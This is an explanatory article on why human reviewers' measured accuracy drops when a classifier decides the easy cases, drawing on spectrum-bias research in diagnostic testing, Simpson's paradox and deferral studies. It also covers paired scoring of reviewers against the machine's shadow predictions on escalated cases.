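# Measuring Human Reviewer Accuracy When Automation Has Removed the Easy Cases

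## Why accuracy depends on which cases are reviewed

Organisations that judge large numbers of cases, such as reported posts, insurance claims or medical images, often let a machine decide the cases on which it is confident and send the rest to human reviewers. This saves labour, but it also changes what the reviewers' accuracy figures mean, because they no longer see the cases that almost anybody would get right. Their measured accuracy can drop in the week the machine is introduced, even though they judge as well as before. It can also end up below the machine's accuracy even where people would do better on every kind of case. Medical researchers have written about a closely related problem in evaluating diagnostic tests since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

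### The review queue

In a confidence-based review queue, a machine, usually a trained classifier, gives each case a score that estimates the probability that the case is positive. A positive case is one the queue is meant to find, such as a post that breaks the rules, a fraudulent claim, or a fracture. A score near 0 or 1 indicates high confidence, and a score near 0.5 indicates almost none. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.95. If the machine gives either answer, positive or negative, a probability of at least 0.95, that answer stands and no person looks at the case. Otherwise the case is escalated to a reviewer (machine-learning researchers say "deferred"). Coverage is the share of all incoming cases that the machine decides alone.

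Suppose a machine receives 10,000 cases, decides 8,000 and escalates the other 2,000 to human reviewers. Its coverage is 80%. If the operator lowers the threshold, coverage rises because the machine now also decides the escalated cases it had come closest to deciding before. The reviewers are left with fewer cases, and those cases are more doubtful on average. The threshold therefore affects both the reviewers' workload and their case mix (the proportions of easy and hard, positive and negative cases in a set), so an operator who changes it to save money will usually change the reviewers' measured accuracy too.

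Some systems apply the threshold to the score itself. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that reads chest X-rays, where an operating threshold determines which images count as abnormal and lead to further testing. The paper treats the threshold as a policy choice, because favouring sensitivity catches more tuberculosis but sends more people for confirmatory tests, while a stricter setting reduces testing but misses more patients. This kind of filter passes on the likely positives, including the obvious ones, whereas a confidence filter passes on the doubtful cases, whether they lean positive or negative.

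### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of cases that a reviewer decides correctly. Sensitivity is the probability that a truly positive case receives a positive decision, and specificity is the probability that a truly negative case receives a negative one. Positive predictive value is the probability that a case with a positive decision is truly positive. All four measures require a reference standard, a procedure for determining the correct answer to each case.

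Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, ties the measures together:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use accuracy in this sense. They point out that if one patient in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate. That is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity alongside accuracy. But employers do judge reviewers by plain accuracy, and the formula is useful because it shows that accuracy depends only on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, all of which filtering can change.

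### Prevalence

Suppose that 2% of incoming cases are positive, and that a machine correctly clears 95% of all cases as negative. The positives all remain, and now make up 40% of the cases left to review. Suppose also that a reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% both before and after the machine is introduced.

| Per 1,000 cases reviewed | 2% positive | 40% positive |
|---|---|---|
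| Truly positive cases | 20 | 400 |
| Correct positive decisions | 18 | 360 |
| False alarms | 49 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 ÷ 67 = 27% | 360 ÷ 390 = 92% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 93.0% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns, but a manager who tracks positive predictive value would see a very large improvement, because far fewer negative cases remain to cause false alarms. Accuracy would decline slightly, because the reviewer is a little weaker on positives than on negatives and now sees many more positives. Accuracy would have risen if the reviewer's sensitivity had exceeded their specificity.

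Changes in prevalence can only move accuracy between sensitivity and specificity, though, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. If a reviewer's sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, accuracy stays between 90% and 95%, whatever the proportion of positives. If the same reviewer's accuracy falls to 80% after filtering begins, sensitivity or specificity must have fallen.

A confidence filter can also lower the prevalence of positives among the cases sent to reviewers. If most positives are blatant, the machine decides those cases itself, and the remaining cases may contain a smaller proportion of positives than the original stream.

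### Difficulty

Sensitivity and specificity can shift with the population of cases, and in a filtered queue they normally do. Introductory teaching usually treats them as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer, describes them as "inherently stable" for practical purposes and mentions only in passing that the choice of population can shift them.

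Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's accuracy depends on who is tested. Many conditions are matters of degree, diagnosed by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For diabetes, one of their examples, the cut-off is a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Any measurement of glucose contains some error. An ordinary error doesn't change the diagnosis for a person whose true value is 11, but a small one can put a person at 7.1 on the wrong side of the cut-off. Mistakes therefore cluster near the cut-off, and the test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of the people tested are near it.

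They simulated this with two populations, each with a disease prevalence of 20%. In the first, values formed a single hump with many people close to the line, and sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. In the second, values fell into two well-separated groups, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. By the accuracy formula, overall accuracy was 93.0% in the first population and 98.8% in the second. Prevalence was the same in both, so the whole gap comes from the number of borderline cases.

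Most review tasks have no underlying measurement as clear as a glucose value, but the same reasoning applies. Posts range from plainly abusive to plainly harmless, and a confidence filter removes both ends of the range. How much this lowers the reviewers' accuracy depends on whether the cases that are difficult for the machine are also difficult for them. A blurred scan is hard for both, but a classifier may give a sarcastic remark a score of 0.5 when a human reader would judge it easily. A queue full of such remarks would barely lower the reviewers' accuracy. In the invented queue, the two kinds of difficulty largely coincide, since the reviewers would be right on 99% of the cases the machine keeps and are right on 80% of the cases it escalates.

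### Spectrum bias

The medical discussion of this problem goes back to *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978). Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a test may look better than it is, both at ruling a disease in and at ruling it out, unless it is evaluated on a broad enough spectrum of patients with and without the disease. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a blood marker of cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which had disappointed after early enthusiasm. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the 1978 article does not use the phrase "spectrum bias", which came later.

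*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues, 1992) shows clearly that a test's accuracy can depend on which patients are tested. The study examined the rapid dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before any tests were run, the clinician recorded each patient's signs and symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory technologists who did not know these estimates then did the dipstick test and a bacterial culture, which served as the reference standard. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 among the 107 patients whom clinicians had rated above 50%, who tended to have many typical symptoms, and 0.56 among the other 259.

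Both groups were tested with the same strip in the same laboratory. If the clinicians had treated the obvious patients at once and sent only the doubtful ones for testing, the laboratory's sensitivity would have fallen towards 0.56 without any fault in its testing.

Researchers disagree about what to call this. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", as do Mulherin and Miller (2002). They argue that variation between groups of patients is inherent in testing, and that a researcher who analyses each group properly and reports the results has made no error. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, keeps the older term for the effect that a change in case mix may have on a test's performance. He is concerned about family doctors who apply a published figure, typically a weighted average over a broad population, to a practice whose patients are different.

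In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call any variation in sensitivity or specificity a spectrum effect, and a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. Their data came from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test followed by colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it found anything abnormal. Of the 1,320 women who had come for routine screening, 5% had disease. The other 461 were at a referral clinic because of earlier abnormal smears, and 62% had disease.

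The referral clinic is in effect a filtered queue. Sensitivity was higher there than in screening (93% against 70%), but specificity was much lower (60% against 94%), because the healthy women at the clinic had already had a smear that looked suspicious. The likelihood ratio of a positive smear fell from 12.3 in screening to 2.3 in the clinic. With these figures, the accuracy formula gives about 93% correct in screening and 80% in the clinic. Case mix probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because specificity at the clinic rose to 77% when pathologists read the slides again without knowing the women's histories, with a second reader and a procedure for settling disagreements.

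If reviewers are 80% accurate on escalated cases, that figure correctly describes their performance on those cases. The mistake occurs when someone applies it to a different mix of cases, for example when a manager takes 80% as the reviewers' accuracy on cases in general. This mistake is the most useful meaning of "spectrum bias" for a review queue, and recognizing where it occurs matters more than the dispute over names.

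The distortion is not always large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity dropped by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. At that rate, a rise in prevalence of a few points would barely change specificity, but a rise from 2% to 40% could change it a great deal.

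### A queue with two human readers

In *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, Willis (2012) compared how accurately the same junior doctors read X-rays that had been flagged as abnormal and X-rays that had not. At a British emergency department in 2002, a radiographer looked at each X-ray first and put a red dot on those that seemed abnormal. The junior doctors then read all of them, and a radiologist's verdict was the reference standard. The analysis covered 967 X-rays. Of those with a red dot, 77% were abnormal, compared with 13% of those without one.

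The doctors' sensitivity was 95.8% on the dotted X-rays and 78.3% on the others, but their specificity was lower on the dotted ones, at 56.0% against 92.3%. Based on the raw counts, they were correct on 85.4% of X-rays with a dot and 90.1% of those without, so the same doctors would have looked about five points less accurate if only the dotted X-rays had been checked. If their sensitivity and specificity had been the same on dotted X-rays as on undotted ones, the larger share of abnormal cases alone would have lowered their accuracy further, to roughly 80%.

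Willis thinks sensitivity and specificity changed mainly because doctors called an X-ray abnormal more readily once they had seen a red dot. He adds that severity almost certainly explains part of the change, because the abnormalities a radiographer notices are the striking ones. The study relied on a single radiologist's opinion, and the doctors' readings and that opinion were not blinded from each other, though he expects these weaknesses to affect X-rays with and without dots about equally. An important difference from a confidence-based queue is that the doctors still read the X-rays with glaring fractures, and found them. A machine that decided those cases itself would have removed these easy successes from the doctors' results.

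### Why reviewers get the opposite of the usual bias

Medical authors mostly worry about accuracy figures that are too high. Kohn and colleagues describe studies that compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues concluded in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (1999) that studies with unrepresentative patients may overestimate accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about tuberculosis software, because a vendor's own image collection may contain an unusually high share of obvious disease.

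Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of an imaginary family doctor choosing a test for bacterial throat infections. In one report, which compares infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In another, from the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and 50% using the second's.

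Leaving out ambiguous cases has a similar effect. Kohn and colleagues describe two studies of bedside ultrasound for deep vein blood clots, with a total of 146 patients, that found a sensitivity of 100% and a pooled specificity of 95%. A third study of 183 consecutive patients required the operator to give an answer even when the scan was unclear, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. The earlier studies may have scored higher because they excluded unclear scans, but Kohn and colleagues only assume this.

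A confidence-based queue also separates clear cases from unclear ones, leaving the clear cases to the machine and sending the unclear ones to human reviewers. The machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps resembles the accuracy found in a study that excludes unclear scans. The reviewers' accuracy is measured only on the unclear cases, and no medical researcher would choose unclear scans alone to estimate how accurate a test is in general.

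Another of Kohn and colleagues' examples, a blood test for acute heart failure in breathless emergency patients, shows how severe this can be. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76% with these 72 included and would have been about 82% without them, so the test must have given the right answer for only a small minority of the 72. A laboratory that received only patients like them would report a very low specificity for the same test.

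## How the usual figures make reviewers look worse than the machine

An organisation that runs a confidence-based queue usually reports the machine's accuracy on the cases it decided and the reviewers' accuracy on the cases it escalated. In the invented queue of 10,000 cases, these figures are 98% and 80%. The reviewers in this queue would be more accurate than the machine on both kinds of case, but a manager who compares the two figures may well conclude that the reviewers are the weak part of the process.

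### The invented queue in full

The table gives the accuracy of both sides on every case, including the cases they don't normally handle. All the numbers are invented.

| | Cases | Machine correct | Reviewers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (the machine decides) | 8,000 | 7,840 (98%) | 7,920 (99%), normally unknown |
| Escalated cases (reviewers decide) | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%), normally unknown | 1,600 (80%) |
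| All cases | 10,000 | 9,040 (90.4%) | 9,520 (95.2%) |

The usual report contains only the machine's 98% on easy cases and the reviewers' 80% on escalated ones, which come from different rows. The 18-point gap therefore combines the difference between machine and reviewers with the difference between easy and hard cases. Reviewers would be 1 point more accurate than the machine on easy cases, and their accuracy would fall 19 points from easy cases to escalated ones, so the difficulty of the cases accounts for more than the whole gap.

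Team accuracy is the share of all incoming cases that the machine and reviewers together decide correctly. Here it is 7,840 + 1,600 = 9,440 cases, or 94.4%, which is 4 points better than the machine alone and 0.8 points worse than the reviewers alone. But reviewers working alone would have to look at 8,000 more cases to make 80 more correct decisions, or 100 extra reviews for each one. Some organisations would accept that much extra work when reading cancer scans, but few would when filtering spam.

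Some published evaluations don't report how accurate reviewers were. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) describes software that predicts how severe a road crash was and defers its least certain cases. At 80% coverage it deferred 144 cases, and the cost of errors on the cases it kept fell by 9% to 12%, depending on the costs assumed. The improvement came from leaving out cases the software was likely to get wrong. Sixteen of the deferred cases were severe crashes. Beyond that, the paper doesn't evaluate them, so a reader can't tell whether a person would have judged them better.

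### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), it occurs when splitting a population into subgroups creates, removes or reverses a statistical link between two variables.

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives a well-known example with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 93.1% of patients with small stones, while percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 86.7%. Open surgery also did better on large stones, at 73.0% against 68.8%. Yet across all patients, open surgery succeeded in 78.0% and the puncture method in 82.6%. Open surgery had the lower overall rate because 263 of its 350 operations were for large stones, which are harder to treat, compared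 with 80 of the 350 puncture operations.

An overall success rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. In the kidney-stone data, small stones made up about 25% of the open operations and 77% of the puncture operations. The difference in shares is as large as it can be in a filtered queue, because the machine decides only easy cases and the reviewers decide only hard ones. The usual report therefore gives the machine's accuracy on easy cases and the reviewers' accuracy on hard ones.

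This makes the problem harder to detect than it was with the kidney stones. Anyone with the surgical records could sort the patients by stone size and see the reversal. An ordinary queue has no reviewer decisions on the easy cases, and it may not have stored the machine's answers on the escalated ones, so sorting the recorded decisions can't show that the reviewers are better on both kinds of case.

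The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives two conditions that each rule out a reversal. The first is that both sides have the same case mix. In the invented queue, the reviewers would be 1 point ahead on easy cases and 20 points ahead on escalated ones, so they would lead by 1 to 20 points on any shared mix, and by 4.8 points if both sides had the queue's actual mix. The second is that one side's worst subgroup result is better than the other side's best. The invented queue does not meet this condition, because the reviewers' 80% on escalated cases is lower than the machine's 98% on easy ones.

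The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the probability of a reversal at no more than 3%, and adds that the estimate's practical value depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible. They are not sensible for a filtered queue, because the simulations drew their tables at random, whereas a confidence filter by design sends the easy cases to the machine and the hard cases to the reviewers.

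### Whether the reviewers help

A manager can calculate team accuracy from the usual report, as long as it also states the coverage: 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%. To find out whether the reviewers help, the manager also needs to know what accuracy would be without them. That depends on how often the machine would have been right on the escalated cases:

team accuracy − machine-alone accuracy = (1 − coverage) × (reviewer accuracy − machine accuracy, both on escalated cases)

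The second bracket is the gain on escalated cases, which is 80 − 60 = 20 points in the invented queue. The machine escalates a fifth of all cases, so the reviewers add 4 points to team accuracy. The next table keeps both published figures fixed and varies only the machine's hidden accuracy.

| Machine's accuracy on escalated cases | Machine alone | Team | Effect of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
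| 60% | 90.4% | 94.4% | +4.0 points |
| 80% | 94.4% | 94.4% | None |
| 85% | 95.4% | 94.4% | −1.0 point |

In the bottom row, the reviewers introduce 100 more errors than they fix, but the usual report would still give 98% for the machine and 80% for the reviewers. The machine could plausibly be right on 85% of the cases it was unsure about. If the threshold is 0.95, it escalates every case where its confidence is 0.85, and if its confidence scores are accurate, it would have been right on 85% of those.

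Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state this as a break-even rule: for any fixed set of escalated cases, review raises expected accuracy if and only if the reviewers are more accurate than the machine on that set. They tested the rule with a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether, on a given day, the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The classifier was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The system escalated 44% of the days, and the classifier would have been right on 93.05% of those. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

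Reviewers with 90% accuracy did harm on the Columbia River, while reviewers with 80% accuracy clearly help in the invented queue. A reviewer's accuracy means little here unless compared with the machine's on the same cases.

Classifiers don't usually do as well on escalated cases as on the rest. This one did because the system escalated cases based on costs as well as confidence. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three, so a day classified as safe was worth checking even if the risk of error was only slightly above 1%. Most of those days were safe. With such costs, review can be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers accuracy, as long as it catches enough of the expensive errors. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every kind of day, but Yu and colleagues warn that real reviewers may do worse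 on difficult ones.

### The opposite error

Suppose the manager now looks only at the escalated cases, where the reviewers are 80% right and the machine would be 60% right. This is the correct comparison for deciding who should handle those cases, and it requires a record of what the machine would have answered. The comparison does not show that the reviewers are 20 points better in general, because the machine escalated the cases where its confidence was low, and those are the ones on which it does worst. Its accuracy over all 10,000 cases is 90.4%.

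The reviewers could even be worse than the machine overall. Suppose they would be right on 92% of the easy cases instead of 99%, perhaps because they get careless when nearly every case is obvious. They would then get 7,360 + 1,600 = 8,960 cases right, or 89.6%, below the machine's 90.4%. Their gain on escalated cases would still be 20 points, and team accuracy would still be 94.4%. The reviewers beat the machine overall only if they would be right on more than 93% of the easy cases, and the organisation can't tell whether they would be unless it sends them some.

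*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians who diagnosed patients with the help of a model, shows how much selection can distort the machine's measured accuracy. The study used 135 predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers picked out 28 that the system could withhold, using their knowledge of which predictions were mostly wrong. The model's average accuracy was 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107, or about 74% overall. Answering yes or no by coin toss would beat the model by 40 points on the 28 predictions and lose to it by 24 points on the full set. The selection was reasonable for the study, because it separated the effect of withholding predictions from the system's skill at choosing which to withhold, but it makes the 10% unsuitable for judging the model in general.

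There is evidence that people can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still be useful in a queue. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues compared an algorithm with doctors at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Several doctors had graded every photograph, and a panel discussion settled the correct answer, so both could be scored on the same images. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors had a lower probability of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images.

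Part of that improvement came from extra grading, though. Once the algorithm had taken over some of the images, Raghu and colleagues used the doctors' grades no longer needed for those images to get more opinions on the rest, so the 3.5% doesn't show what a single doctor would achieve on the deferred images.

Gupta et al. (2019) found in an experiment that people and an AI system together could classify better than the AI alone, but only when the AI chose which cases to hand over. Handing cases over helped even when the people performed poorly. When people chose which cases to give to the AI, the results suffered because people were bad at judging their own ability.

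Reviewers and a machine with similar overall accuracy may also be right about quite different cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. Always picking the correct answer when either side had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, so on 12.7% of all items the committees were right and the AI was wrong. Yet the routing methods in the study added little to the accuracy of the better side. Reviewers are useful in a queue only if they are right where the machine is wrong and the filter finds those cases.

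### A measured case: wildlife images

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how people perform on the cases a machine sets aside. The images came from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten photographs contain no animal, because heat or wind often triggers the camera. People had to say whether an animal was present, which can be hard when the animal is camouflaged or far away.

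A group of AI models gave each image a combined score, and the system deferred images whose score fell between a lower and an upper limit. To set these limits, the researchers tried many pairs of values and used volunteers' past labels to calculate how accurate the models and people would be together. They chose a pair that deferred about 1% of images. Overall, an individual volunteer was right 96.1% of the time in this analysis, and the model was right 97.2% of the time.

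The system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, of which 603 contained animals and 694 were empty. The model's accuracy was 0.978 on the images it kept and 0.577 on the deferred ones, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model, and 61.9% of the time when told that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think knowing this may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's answer tended to make people less accurate.

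The usual report on this system would give 97.8% accuracy for the machine and about 60% for people. Part of that gap exists because the participants were newcomers with a short training session, not the project's volunteers. But the comparison is misleading mostly because the model was also close to guessing on the deferred images.

It would be just as misleading to set the participants' 61.9% against the 50% that Bondi and colleagues give for the model alone. They had chosen the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, which was useful for studying how people respond to correct and incorrect answers. Among all deferred images, the model was right on 57.7%. Participants who did not see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting these figures to match the full set of deferred images gives

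0.577 × 66.3% + 0.423 × 50.5% ≈ 60%

On this rough estimate, people scored about 2 points higher than the model, whereas the paper's comparison suggests 12. With only 80 images, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. People and the model also tended to struggle with the same images, which limits how much people can add.

The way the system chose images also favours people in any comparison on the deferred set. It deferred images with scores at which the model was more likely to be wrong than a person, judging by the volunteers' past labels, so it selected images partly because people had done relatively well on them. A plain confidence filter would probably have sent people some images on which they had no advantage. Even with this selection, the participants were only about 2 points ahead, which suggests that the advantage predicted from past labels did not carry over well to new people.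 Bondi and colleagues warn that historical labels may not predict how people perform in such a system.

### Which comparison to use

The right comparison depends on which cases a decision would affect. If an organisation is considering replacing its reviewers with the machine, the machine would take over only the escalated cases. The reviewers' accuracy on easy cases is irrelevant, because the machine decides those either way. In the invented queue, removing the reviewers would lose 400 correct decisions out of 2,000.

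Moving the threshold affects only the cases near it, and the average over the whole queue can be a poor guide to those. Suppose the operator has the machine decide another 500 cases, the ones it came closest to deciding before, and that it would be right on 84% of them and the reviewers on 82% (again, invented numbers). The machine would get 420 right and the reviewers 410, so team accuracy would rise from 94.4% to 94.5% with 500 fewer reviews, even though the reviewers are 20 points better than the machine over the escalated cases as a whole. The reviewers' measured accuracy would fall from 80% to 79.3% because they would have lost some of their easier cases. To move the threshold the other way, the operator would need to know how accurate reviewers are on the cases the machine only just keeps.

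A choice between all-human and all-machine handling affects every case, so the comparison has to cover all incoming cases in their normal proportions. The 95.2% for reviewers also assumes that they would still get 80% of the hard cases right if these were mixed with easy ones, which may not be true. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to judge whether galaxies were smooth or non-smooth in images that a system had deferred. People whose set consisted mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than people with a more balanced set. Deferral can easily produce such lopsided sets. At 90% coverage, the three deferral methods the paper tested on chest X-rays deferred between 38% and 48% of the images in the rarer class. A trial in which reviewers handle an ordinary mix of cases would be safer than combining figures from separate queues.

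| Decision | Cases to compare on | Invented queue |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reviewers with the machine | All escalated cases | Reviewers 80%, machine 60% |
| Lower the threshold so that the machine decides 500 more cases | The 500 escalated cases nearest the threshold | Reviewers 82%, machine 84% |
| Choose all-human or all-machine handling | All incoming cases | Reviewers 95.2%, machine 90.4% |

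## Comparing reviewers and machine on the same escalated cases

Reports usually omit the machine's accuracy on the escalated cases, but it is often easy to obtain. The classifier computes a score before escalating a case, so the operator only needs to save the answer that score implies.

### Recording the machine's answer

A shadow prediction is the answer the machine would have given on an escalated case, recorded but not acted on. The operator should store it at the moment of escalation, along with the score, the threshold and the model version. Rerunning the model months later is risky because the developers may have retrained it by then, perhaps on the reviewers' decisions about these same cases, which would make it look more accurate than the version that escalated them.

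A cut-off turns the machine's score into an answer. A score of 0.4 is positive if the cut-off is 0.3 but negative if it is 0.5. The operator should use the cut-off that would apply if the machine decided every case, and fix it before seeing any results. In their study of diabetic eye disease, Raghu and colleagues set the cut-off so that the algorithm referred as many patients to specialists as the doctors did. Otherwise the algorithm could have caught more disease just by referring more people.

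Reviewers should not see the shadow prediction before they decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. For conditions the model mostly got wrong, 62% of their treatment decisions were right without its predictions and 50% with them. Reviewers who see the machine's answers will copy some of its mistakes, and the comparison will then understate their accuracy on their own.

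Hiding the model's answer does not fully restore unaided judgement. When a message told the clinicians that the model was deferring to them, they recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and they withheld needed treatments more often than they had without the model. In the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues, people who knew that the system had deferred did slightly better. Reviewers in a working queue nearly always know why a case was sent to them, so measuring their accuracy there is safer than using a figure from a trial without a machine.

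The operator then scores both answers against the same reference standard, which may itself contain errors, and includes every escalated case or a random sample of them. Experimenters sometimes have good reasons to be more selective. For their galaxy experiment, Pesenti and colleagues removed poor-quality images, galaxies seen edge-on, and images on which fewer than 60% of earlier annotators had agreed. A manager who filtered a review queue this way would exclude many of the cases that make human reviewers necessary.

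### Scoring in pairs

Each escalated case now has two scored answers, which gives four possible combinations. The numbers for the 2,000 cases in the queue are again invented.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Reviewer wrong | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

The gain on escalated cases is (600 − 200) ÷ 2,000, or 20 points. The 1,200 cases on which reviewer and machine were both right or both wrong don't affect it. In a yes-or-no queue, those are the cases on which they gave the same answer. An organisation that only wants to know the gain therefore needs to establish correct answers only for the 800 disagreements. It needs them for the other cases too if it wants to report the accuracy rates of 80% and 60%.

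A different batch of 2,000 cases would have given a slightly different gain. If b is the number of cases that only the reviewer got right, c the number that only the machine got right, and n the number of pairs, the standard error of the gain is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error here is √720 ÷ 2,000, or 1.34 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points, from 17.4 to 22.6. With a random sample of 200 escalated cases and the same proportions, the interval would be ±8.3 points, which is still narrow enough to show that the reviewers help.

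Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of cases would give ±2.8 points, so pairing makes little difference in this table. It matters more when the reviewers and the machine tend to get the same cases wrong. If the accuracies were still 80% and 60% but the machine had been wrong on every case a reviewer got wrong, there would be 400 cases that only the reviewer got right. The paired interval would then shrink to about ±1.8 points.

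McNemar's test addresses a narrower question, whether chance alone could explain the difference. If the two sides were equally accurate, each of the 800 cases that only one of them got right would be as likely to favour the machine as the reviewer, like 800 tosses of a coin. About 400 should then favour the reviewers, with a standard deviation of 14. The actual number is 600. The test statistic is

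(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 400² ÷ 800 = 200

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the sides were equally accurate. The test doesn't measure how large the gain is. In a big enough queue, even a gain of a tenth of a point would pass it, so the interval is the more useful thing to report.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If fifty reports concern the same post, or one careless reviewer handled a quarter of the queue, that assumption fails and the true uncertainty is larger. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* uses a mixed-effects model to handle a similar problem, since each clinician treated several patients and several clinicians saw the same patient. The model allows for differences in how good the clinicians are and how hard the patients are.

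### The gain as a causal effect

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this subtraction also estimates a causal effect. The paper uses potential outcomes, a standard tool for evaluating drugs and policies. Every escalated case has two potential outcomes. T(1) is 1 if the reviewer's decision would be right and 0 if wrong, and T(0) is the same for the machine's decision. The effect of giving the case to a reviewer is T(1) − T(0). In the invented queue, the effect is +1 for 600 cases, −1 for 200 and 0 for the other 1,200.

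Researchers can normally observe only one of the two outcomes. A patient who takes a drug cannot also go without it, so a trial can't measure the drug's effect on that patient and has to compare the averages of two groups. Software can answer an escalated case without affecting what happens, so a shadow prediction supplies the missing outcome. The gain on escalated cases is the average of T(1) − T(0) over those cases, which Palomba and colleagues call the average treatment effect on the deferred. They can't calculate the same average for the cases the machine decides, because no reviewer has answered those.

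They also prove that what reviewers add to team accuracy equals the share of cases escalated times the reviewers' gain over the machine on those cases. In the invented queue, that is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The other cases add nothing to the difference because the team uses the machine's answer on them.

According to Palomba and colleagues, earlier research on deferral normally reported only the accuracy of the whole system. A reader who sees a rise of 4 points may think the reviewers contribute little, although they raise accuracy by 20 points on the cases they handle. An outside auditor who can't obtain the individual shadow predictions can still use the formula to calculate this gain from the team's accuracy, the machine's overall accuracy and the share escalated. Here, the auditor would divide the 4-point rise by the escalated share of 0.2 to get 20 points.

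The framework assumes that sending one case to a reviewer does not affect the result of another case. This can only be roughly true of people, because their accuracy may depend on what else is in their queue.

### Gains on real data

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones that people had already labelled. They trained the system on 70% of each dataset, used 10% to set the threshold and measured the gain on the remaining 20%. The table gives their results for the method with the best team accuracy on each dataset.

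| Dataset | Task | Gain on escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| cifar10h | Sort 10,000 images into ten categories | 26.5 points at 90% coverage |
| hatespeech | Sort 25,000 tweets into hate speech, other offensive language, or neither | 29.5 points at 90% coverage |
| xray-airspace | Find airspace opacities in 4,400 chest X-rays | 20.9 points at 80% coverage |
| galaxyzoo | Say whether the galaxy in each of 10,000 images is smooth | 9.6 points at 90% coverage, not significant after correction |
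| synth | Classify 50,000 generated cases with simulated experts | 41.7 points at 90% coverage |

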